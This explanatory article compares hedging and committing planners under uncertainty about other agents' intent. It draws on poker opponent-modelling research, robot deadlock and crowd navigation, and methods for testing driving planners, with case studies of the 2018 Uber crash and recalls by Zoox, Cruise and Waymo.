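Randomising protects the defender against every attacker, but it also prevents the defender from doing better against a predictable one, because the average loss is always 1.2. If past attacks suggest that this attacker goes to A 70% of the time, always guarding A would lose only 0.6 on average. Guarding A more often than the randomising defender does, but not always, would give an average loss between 0.6 and 1.2.

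| Probability of guarding A | Expected loss if the 70% model is right | Worst expected loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Each step down the table saves 0.3 if the model is right and risks 0.4 if the attacker is exploiting the defender. The steps are worth taking only if the model is more than 57% likely to be right.

Poker researchers have studied this trade-off because a player's strategy is hidden much as an intent is. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) compares three ways of responding to a belief about an opponent's strategy. The first maximises expected winnings over the whole belief, as a hedging planner does. The second plays the best response to the MAP estimate. The third, Thompson sampling, draws one strategy at random from the belief before each hand and plays the best response to it.

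"Bayes' Bluff: Opponent Modelling in Poker" calls the MAP response "potentially dangerous", partly because a best response to one peak of a belief may be poor if the belief has several. But in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, the three methods won about equally often against fixed opponents. In matches against a player with an unbeatable strategy, one of the 1,000 strategies in the belief held most of the probability in under 20 hands, which left almost nothing to hedge over.

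Against an opponent that adapted during the match, the hedging player did substantially worse than the other two players. Southey and colleagues say this may have been because its belief stayed split between strategies that called for very different play. They draw no firm conclusion, because all three players wrongly assumed the opponent's strategy was fixed. Still, the result suggests that averaging over several wrong models can be worse than acting on one of them.

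A best response to a single model can do badly against opponents that differ from the model. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built best responses to seven poker programs and tested each one against its intended opponent and the other programs. They compared these with a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, which is designed to be hard to beat and doesn't model its opponent. The table shows the results for four of the programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750.

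| Program modelled | Best response: against it / against the rest | Restricted response: against it / against the rest | Near-equilibrium: against it / against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1239 | 106 / −11 | 111 / 52 | 70 / 54 |

Each best response usually wins most against the program it models and loses to the others on average, sometimes heavily. Even a small modelling error can reduce winnings. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how long their designers ran the same calculation, yet the best response to S1399 won 30% less against S1239 than the best response to S1239 did.

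The researchers' remedy is to use the restricted responses in the table. To compute one, the designer assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability w and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a coin toss, seen only by the opponent, that decides whether they must follow the model or can play freely. The restricted response is an equilibrium strategy at w = 0 and a full best response to the model at w = 1. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or a lower worst-case loss wins more against the model than a restricted response does.

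This method doesn't help much in the guarding game. The trade-off is a straight line, so the restricted response jumps from guarding A 60% of the time to always guarding it as w passes 0.57. The method finds better compromises in poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a restricted response with w at 0.5 kept 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its worst-case loss.

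*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) also describes an opponent who sets a trap by playing badly at first, waiting for the agent to exploit this, and then exploiting the agent's new strategy. Li and Huang's method limits the agent's losses by testing the strategy instead of trusting the model of the opponent. It builds a restricted response from the opponent's confirmed mistakes, calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and plays it only if that amount is within a set limit.

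In a test against an opponent that sets this trap, the method lost 0.009 chips per hand with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. Playing a full best response half the time and the equilibrium the other half wasn't safe, because an opponent could win up to 2.04 chips per hand against that mixture.

This safety makes the method slow to exploit weak play. When opponents' mistakes were small and spread over many decisions, it exploited only one of 12 opponents after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. A car sees most pedestrians for a few seconds, so it will rarely confirm such a pattern in a single encounter. A road scene is also much too large for the planner to calculate an exact worst case. A driving planner can still follow the method's order of work, first choosing a plan using the belief, then checking that plan against responses that are unlikely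 under the belief.

### When both sides wait

Most people on the road share the car's goal of avoiding a collision, so hiding the car's next move from them would only cause trouble. The difficulty is deciding who goes first.

Suppose two robots stop on either side of a narrow doorway. Each has the following costs.

| This robot's action | The other goes | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 20 | 0 |
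| Wait | 1 | 2 |

If q is the probability that the other robot will go, the expected loss is 20 × q for going and 2 − q for waiting, so a hedging robot waits whenever q is above 0.095.

Suppose both robots use this rule and start with q at 0.5. Both wait. Each sees the other standing still, which is twice as likely from a robot that means to give way as from one that means to go first. So q falls to 0.33, 0.20, 0.11 and then 0.06. Both then set off at the same moment and have to brake. Two committing robots make the same mistake after the first observation, because each then rates the other as more likely to give way than to go first.

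Neither hedging nor committing to the most likely intent settles who goes first if both robots have the same costs and the same belief. Robots can also come to a standstill without any uncertainty about intent. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, analyse controllers that only react to nearby robots to avoid collisions, which can stop a whole group before any robot has reached its goal.

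The robots need some difference between them, such as a rule that the one on the left has priority or a random delay before each tries again. A visible commitment also works. Suppose one robot starts a moment earlier, and the other treats that movement as ten times as likely from a robot that means to go first as from one that doesn't. The second robot's q rises from 0.06 to 0.38, and it keeps waiting. Even a weak signal is enough because the threshold is so low.

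### The freezing robot problem

Uncertain predictions are one cause of the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops because its planner finds no acceptable path through a crowd. The further ahead the planner looks, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas together cover the whole route. But Trautman and Krause (2010) argue in *Unfreezing the robot* that better predictions wouldn't solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also reports that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's path perfectly, if its planner has no model of cooperation.

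Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with a gap of 60 centimetres between them, and the robot needs 80. If the robot keeps moving, each person will shift 10 centimetres to the side. A planner that treats their paths as fixed will never find the wider gap, because it opens only in response to the robot. Hedging can't help, since the gap is 60 centimetres in every future the planner considers.

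Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested a planner that assumes people will make room for the robot. It predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It calculates how likely each path is on its own, then lowers the probability of any combination in which two agents come too close. Combinations in which everyone gives way a little become the most probable. The robot takes the first step of its path in the best combination it finds, then repeats the calculation.

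This planner commits to the single most probable combination of paths, and it keeps moving because that combination includes people's reactions to it. One version used a single known destination for each person, while another used a probability distribution over several destinations, learned from where people tended to linger.

The researchers completed 488 runs with the robot on a 6-metre route through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than twice as often as the cooperative planner with a single destination, and more than three times as often as the cooperative planner with several destinations. Modelling cooperation and keeping a belief over destinations therefore both appear to have helped. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control.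 A planner that only reacted to obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

Conditions in the cafeteria may have made cooperation easier. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd. People in denser crowds hardly saw the robot in its original form, so the researchers gave it a body the size of a human torso, a head and a sun hat. A planner that relies on people to move aside is dangerous around anyone who hasn't seen the robot or can't move.

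A robot can also ask for room. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier systems that do this through speech, movement or a light touch. A spoken request can work on people who are standing still and would otherwise have no reason to step aside.

### Committing to an action but not to a belief

Some robot controllers avoid deadlock by forming a firm preference for one side even when the evidence is even. Researchers call the method nonlinear opinion dynamics. The robot keeps a number z between −1 for passing on the left and +1 for passing on the right, which changes over time according to

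rate of change of z = −z + tanh(k · z + b)

Here b is a small bias from the evidence, and k sets how strongly the current preference reinforces itself. If k is below 1 and there is no bias, z settles at 0 and the robot stays undecided. If k is above 1, the undecided state is unstable, so any small disturbance moves z away from 0. With a bias of 0.05, z settles at only 0.10 when k is 0.5 but at 0.96 when k is 2. The controller can raise k as the other person gets closer, so the robot commits before it runs out of room.

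This is an argument for committing, but only to the robot's own action, because the number z describes which side the robot will take, not what the other person wants. A branching plan can start with an equally decisive movement and still keep a continuation ready in case the other person doesn't respond as expected.

For example, the doorway robot could roll forward slowly, ready to stop. Suppose the penalty for this is 0.5 if the other robot waits and 3 if it goes, because the doorway robot then has to stop and make room.

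| Action | Average cost if q stays at 0.5 | Average cost if rolling forward lowers q to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | — |
| Wait | 1.5 | — |
| Roll forward, ready to stop | 1.75 | 1.0 |

A planner that treats the other robot's behaviour as fixed will wait, because 1.5 is less than 1.75, while one that predicts the effect of its own movement will roll forward. A hedging planner that hesitates too much may therefore need a better model of how others react rather than a rule that ignores the less likely intents.

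Solving a game doesn't automatically provide a model of how the other agent reacts to the planner. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent takes the other's plan as given, so the calculation may leave out the benefit of persuading the other agent to yield. The designer can instead treat the planner as choosing first and predict the other agent's best reply to each option. But if the other agent plans the same way, both may try to go first. In driving, signaling an intent to go first is safe only if the car can still stop when the other driver doesn't yield.

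### Probing

Rolling forward also reveals something about the other agent. An action chosen partly for what it will reveal is called a probe, and neither a committing planner nor QMDP gives it any extra value for that information.

Suppose a car and another driver have both stopped at a junction, and the car's planner assigns a probability of 0.6 to the driver giving way. Going carries a penalty of 0 if the driver gives way and 100 if not. Edging forward carries a penalty of 2 and reveals whether the driver will give way. Waiting another second carries a penalty of 1 and reveals nothing, because the driver would hesitate for now either way. Once the driver's intent is clear, the car either goes with no further penalty or lets the driver pass with a penalty of 3, so the expected further penalty is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

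| Action | QMDP's estimate of the average cost | True average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 40 | 40 |
| Edge forward, then decide | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Wait a second, then continue as well as possible | 2.2 | 4.2 |

QMDP assumes the intent will become known whatever the planner does, so the planner waits. A second later the belief is the same, and the planner waits again. After ten seconds it has accumulated a penalty of 10 and learned nothing about the intent.

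A committing planner treats the driver as certain to give way, so it has no reason to find out more and goes, at a true average cost of 40. If the probability of giving way were 0.4, it would assume the driver was about to go and would wait.

To estimate the value of a probe, a planner has to predict how each of its actions would change its belief and what it would do next. Full POMDP methods do this, including POMCPOW in the freeway study. A simpler method is to reward actions that are likely to make the belief more certain. But that can make a car probe when the result wouldn't change its plan, such as when it has to stop for a red light anyway.

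One noisy probe may not be enough. If the driver's response to edging forward is misleading one time in ten, a sign that they will give way raises the probability that they actually will from 0.6 to 0.93. Going would still carry an average penalty of about 7, so edging forward again, at a penalty of 2, would be worthwhile. A second, independent sign would raise the probability to 0.99.

The planner also has to account for its own influence on how the other driver behaves. A driver who intended to go first may stop because the planner's car moved. The likelihood of an observation must therefore depend on the car's action as well as the driver's intent. Otherwise the planner may infer that the driver is patient and rely on that patience later, when the driver has no reason to yield.

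Without probing, a planner can fail to correct a wrong estimate of the other agent. Southey and colleagues tested an older poker program that estimated its opponent's strategy from how often it had seen each action. After a few bad hands, the program could wrongly estimate that the opponent always held winning cards and begin to fold. Once it folded, it no longer saw the opponent's cards and couldn't correct the mistake. Similarly, a car that waits for every driver can't learn which ones would have let it go. The MAP response can also get stuck this way if it keeps playing one strategy. Thompson sampling occasionally tries a response to a less likely strategy, but a car using it would need to keep each sampled strategy for a whole encounter to avoid constantly changing its plan.

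Too much probing can also lose money. Li and Huang compared their method with one that tested suspected weaknesses in a tenth of its hands and exploited them only after winning enough money to confirm them. Against three of 24 opponents, the testing method never gathered enough evidence and lost money overall because it kept paying for the tests.

On the road, a probe should be easy to undo. A car creeping at 1 metre per second stops in about 30 centimetres, assuming a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second it needs about 3 metres, and a pedestrian who steps out in response may already be closer than that.

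## Testing a planner before relying on it

When a car passes a pedestrian on the wrong side, its planning rule may be at fault, or the rule may be sound but working from a bad belief about the pedestrian's intent. The two failures look the same to an observer, but a tester can tell them apart by checking the belief first, then the list of intents it covers, and finally how the car moves.

### Checking the probabilities

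A belief is calibrated if its probabilities match how often each intent turns out to be true. When the car gives its leading intent a probability of 0.95, that intent should be correct 95% of the time.

Suppose a prediction given a probability of 0.95 is true only 80% of the time. With the pedestrian costs used earlier, both planners still pass, at a true average cost of 20, when slowing would have cost 10. Underconfidence does less harm here because it only makes the hedging planner slow when it could have passed.

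Overconfidence and underconfidence both show up in a driving log. An overconfident car makes wrong passes shortly after assigning high probabilities to its predictions, while an underconfident one keeps slowing for people who then do what it predicted.

To measure calibration, the tester groups recorded encounters by stated probability and compares that probability with how often people acted as predicted. Each encounter should count once, at the moment the car had to decide, because 25 successive beliefs about one pedestrian share the same outcome. Fifty encounters are enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.8, since the leading intent would be wrong two or three times at 0.95 and about ten times at 0.8. Higher thresholds need more data. If the penalty for a wrong pass is 1,000, the car should pass only above 0.99, and the tester needs about 300 encounters without an error to be reasonably sure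 that the error rate is below 1%.

A good overall result can hide a bad one in particular scenes. Suppose a car assigns a probability of 0.95 to its prediction in each of 1,000 encounters, 100 of them with a pedestrian who has just looked back.

| Pedestrian | Encounters | Correct predictions | True frequency | Average cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking steadily | 900 | 873 | 0.97 | 3 |
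| Has just looked back | 100 | 77 | 0.77 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 5 |

The belief looks perfectly calibrated overall, but the car should slow for everyone who has just looked back.

In April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon-owned company, crashed in Las Vegas. The crash involved overconfidence in one kind of scene, in which another car creeps out of a driveway and then stops. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a robotaxi traveling above 40 miles per hour could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and then be unable to respond in time when it didn't. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the company said its robotaxi had predicted that the other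 car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped completely.

Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour, so a calibration test that pooled all speeds could easily have missed it. The company doesn't disclose what probability its software assigned to the car pulling out, or whether the planner also considered the car stopping, so the crash isn't evidence against either planning rule. A hedging planner that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the wrong intent may act the same as a committing one.

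A calibrated belief can also be too vague to be useful. If 70% of pedestrians go right, a predictor that always assigns that a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but a hedging planner that uses it slows every time, at a cost of 10. Suppose a better predictor splits the same pedestrians into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45 of going right. The planner then passes in the first group and slows in the second, for an average cost of 7.5. Predictors are therefore worth comparing by the cost of the decisions they lead to, as well as by their calibration.

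### Checking for missing intents

A hedging planner can't give weight to an intent that its predictor doesn't list. If 2% of pedestrians stop in the road and the predictor lists only "left" and "right", a calibration test will show only a small error, but the planner will be unprepared for every pedestrian who stops.

Many cars rely on neural networks that predict several possible paths, called modes, for each road user. In mode collapse, the network produces only the most likely mode, or merges two modes into a single path that nobody could take. A hedging planner that receives only the most likely mode has no alternatives to hedge against, so in practice it commits to that mode.

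Hugenholtz (2024), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, tested four predictors on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, and found that mode collapse occurs. Standard tests can miss it because they measure the distance between predicted and actual paths. Two predictors can have similar average errors even though only one correctly predicts which car will go first at a junction.

Hugenholtz's test therefore covers only pairs of cars whose paths begin apart and later come within 1.5 metres of each other, with both cars reaching the shared stretch within 6 seconds. The test determines which car went first from the direction of one car relative to the other. At a crossing, this direction turns clockwise if one car goes first and anticlockwise if the other does. Predictions count only up to the point where the cars could no longer change the order by braking or accelerating.

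The test uses two measures from earlier work. The correct rate is how often the most likely prediction has the right order, and the coverage rate is how often at least one prediction does. A planner that commits to the most likely prediction depends on the correct rate, while one that hedges depends on the coverage rate and on sound probabilities for the predictions it receives.

The predictors did better as the cars approached each other, but sometimes still missed the actual order just before the interaction. Results on one set of recordings may not carry over to another. Hugenholtz points out that an earlier predictor's coverage of interactions differed by almost 50% between nuScenes and a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. A tester should therefore use scenes from the roads where the car will drive.

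The tester also needs to check combinations of intents. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge, and each goes first half the time. A predictor that treats them separately gives each car a 0.5 probability of going. If the planner multiplies these probabilities, it assigns 0.25 to both cars going and 0.25 to both waiting, although neither ever happens. Predictors that forecast the whole scene together can avoid this error, but they can't list every combination in a busy scene.

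Some methods of estimating other agents' goals cannot represent two separate intents. Jain and colleagues mention an efficient method that allows only one peak in the belief. If two possible goals are far apart, that peak may fall between them, at a point that matches neither goal.

Designers also remove intents to save computing time, and several small omissions can add up. Suppose a planner assigns probability 0.88 to walking on to the right and 0.04 to each of three ways of turning back. If passing on the left carries a penalty of 100 in all three turning-back cases and none otherwise, its average penalty is 12, so the car should slow. A planner that drops every intent below 0.05 keeps only the first, calculates a penalty of zero, and passes. Testers can catch this by running the same scenes offline with the full list of intents and checking whether any decisions change. The log should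 also record the total probability dropped at each step.

Bayes' rule only compares the intents on the list, so it can't by itself show that one is missing. In the earlier example, the car predicts a step of 0.2 metres to the right or left, and σ is 0.3 metres. If the pedestrian sprints 1 metre straight towards the car, both intents fit equally badly and the belief doesn't change. But the likelihood under each intent is only about 0.003, compared with 0.71 and 0.88 for the small step in that example. A car that monitors these values can slow when they remain low, even if it can't identify what the pedestrian is doing.

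### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board described how the car's predictions had changed before the crash.

The system classified each object it detected, for example as a vehicle or a bicycle. It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using those earlier positions.

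| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
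| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the system discarded the evidence of her movement each time it reclassified her. The design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system assigned them no goal. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

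The NTSB describes a system that generated several possible paths for each object but doesn't say how the planner weighed them, so the crash isn't evidence for either planning rule. Hedging across the predictions in the table probably wouldn't have helped, because none of them put the pedestrian in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could have let the car stop in time. The car was then about 46 metres away, travelling at about 20 metres per second, and needed about 42 metres to stop under the system's own braking limits. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. The system then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this pause to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. Like the switching margins and dwell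 times that steady a committing planner, it made the system steadier but slower to respond.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object.

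A tester can look for the same fault by replaying a recorded crossing and changing the label every few steps. If the measured positions stay the same, the predicted path should change very little. A path that jumps back to "staying still" at each new label shows that the system is discarding evidence.

The car should also have a way to brake that doesn't depend on guessing the goal correctly. Uber's system switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated the collision with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

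### Measuring how the car moves

Recordings are suitable for testing a planner's beliefs about other people's goals, but less so for testing the planner itself. In a replay, other people follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a driver who gave way in the recording will give way again even if the new planner behaves differently. Testing the planner's behaviour requires simulated people who react to the car, preferably based on a different model from the planner's own.

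The tester should start both planners from the same position, with the same true intent and the same random noise, and sort the trials by the belief just before the planners' commands first differ. In most encounters, the other agent's intent is too clear to distinguish the planners. If the most likely intent has a probability above 0.9 in 950 of 1,000 random trials, the planners may differ in only the other 50. The tester should instead run several hundred trials in each probability band, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8, and weight the results by how often the car meets each band on the road.

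| Measure | How to calculate it | Possible sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Number of trials with contact | One planner collides in trials that the other completes |
| Smallest gap | Shortest distance between the two road users in each trial | The narrowest 5% of gaps are much smaller with one planner |
| Delay | Extra time compared with a car that knows the intent | The car waits although its belief is already clear |
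| Control variation | Sum of the squared changes between successive commands | Commands vary a lot while the belief is steady |
| Reversals | Number of changes of direction above a set size | The car switches sides when the evidence barely changes |

The smallest gaps are useful to measure because collisions are rare, and a planner can have none in a hundred trials while often passing much too close. The average gap is less informative because many wide passes can hide a few narrow ones.

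A reversal should count only if it exceeds a minimum size. In the earlier example with two goals on a line, the committing planner's commands were +1, −1 and +1, while the hedging planner's were +0.04, −0.04 and +0.06. Both change direction twice, so a simple count would not distinguish the committing planner's violent swerves from the hedging planner's barely noticeable corrections. The sum of squared changes is 8 for the committing planner and about 0.016 for the hedging planner.

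A tester should measure delay as well as safety, because a planner can avoid collisions by hardly moving. Sunberg and Kochenderfer warn that a car can create danger by being cautious in a way that human drivers aren't, so the tester should also record how hard the vehicles behind it have to brake.

### Changing the intent midway

If every simulated person keeps the same intent throughout, the tests favour a planner that quickly becomes certain of that intent and never revises its belief. Some trials should therefore have people change their minds at different distances from the car.

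Suppose a pedestrian walks right for three seconds and then turns back while a car approaches at 10 metres per second. The car uses the same predicted steps and σ as before. With the pedestrian costs, the hedging planner stops passing when b(right) falls below 0.9, and the committing planner changes its plan when it falls below 0.5. If both then brake at 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time only if it is at least this far away when the pedestrian turns:

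| How the belief treats intent | Hedging planner | Committing planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a change at each step | 12 m | 16 m |
| Never changes | 34 m | 40 m |

The hedging planner needs 4 to 6 metres less distance than the committing planner. With either planner, a belief update that allows for the other agent changing its goal reduces the distance by more than 20 metres, so a tester who sees late braking should check the belief update before the planning rule.

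The robotaxi company Cruise blamed a collision in June 2022 on the other car's sudden change of direction. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), one of its driverless cars was turning left as an oncoming car approached at about 40 miles per hour in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25. The Cruise car predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into its path, and braked hard mid-turn. The oncoming car instead left the lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

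Cruise states that its system faced "two different risk scenarios" and picked the one that seemed less likely to end in a serious crash. That description fits both a planner that weighs several outcomes and one that acts on a single prediction. Cruise gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from its account which kind the car had. It also states that the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

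Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), attached to the filing, explains that the company filed the recall after NHTSA suggested this as the way to inform the public. It also quotes the police report, which found the other driver most at fault.

The other driver may have changed their mind, or may always have meant to go straight from the wrong lane, and a test should include both cases. The lane made a right turn likely, but the speed was evidence against it. At 40 miles per hour, a turn with a radius of 10 metres would require a sideways acceleration of about 32 metres per second squared, more than three times that of gravity, so the driver would have had to slow down a great deal first. A tester can vary the speed of a simulated car in a turning lane and check that the planner's estimated probability of a turn falls when the car doesn't brake in time to make one.

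Such cases rarely appear in random trials. Cruise reported one incident of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. If simulated traffic produced them at the same rate, a 500-trial test would have about a 0.4% chance of including one. A more efficient method is to rerun every simulated emergency stop with the second most likely intent as the true one. In a case like Cruise's, this would show whether a stop that is safe if the oncoming car turns leaves the robotaxi exposed to a collision if it doesn't.

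### Testing again after an update

A new predictor can change what a car does even if its planning rules stay the same. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The robotaxis had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It did not cause this problem until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the system could classify a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and direct it to move. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November.

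Testing the predictor alone might not have revealed this fault, because it came from how an existing rule responded to the new predictions. After each update, the tester should rerun the old scenes with the complete system and examine every changed decision, including those where the predictions became more accurate. Some requirements should also hold regardless of the planner's belief about other agents' goals. For example, Waymo changed its software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for a school bus.

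Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the update had been adequate. Most of the school bus incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes, so it is unclear whether they involved errors in predicting intent.
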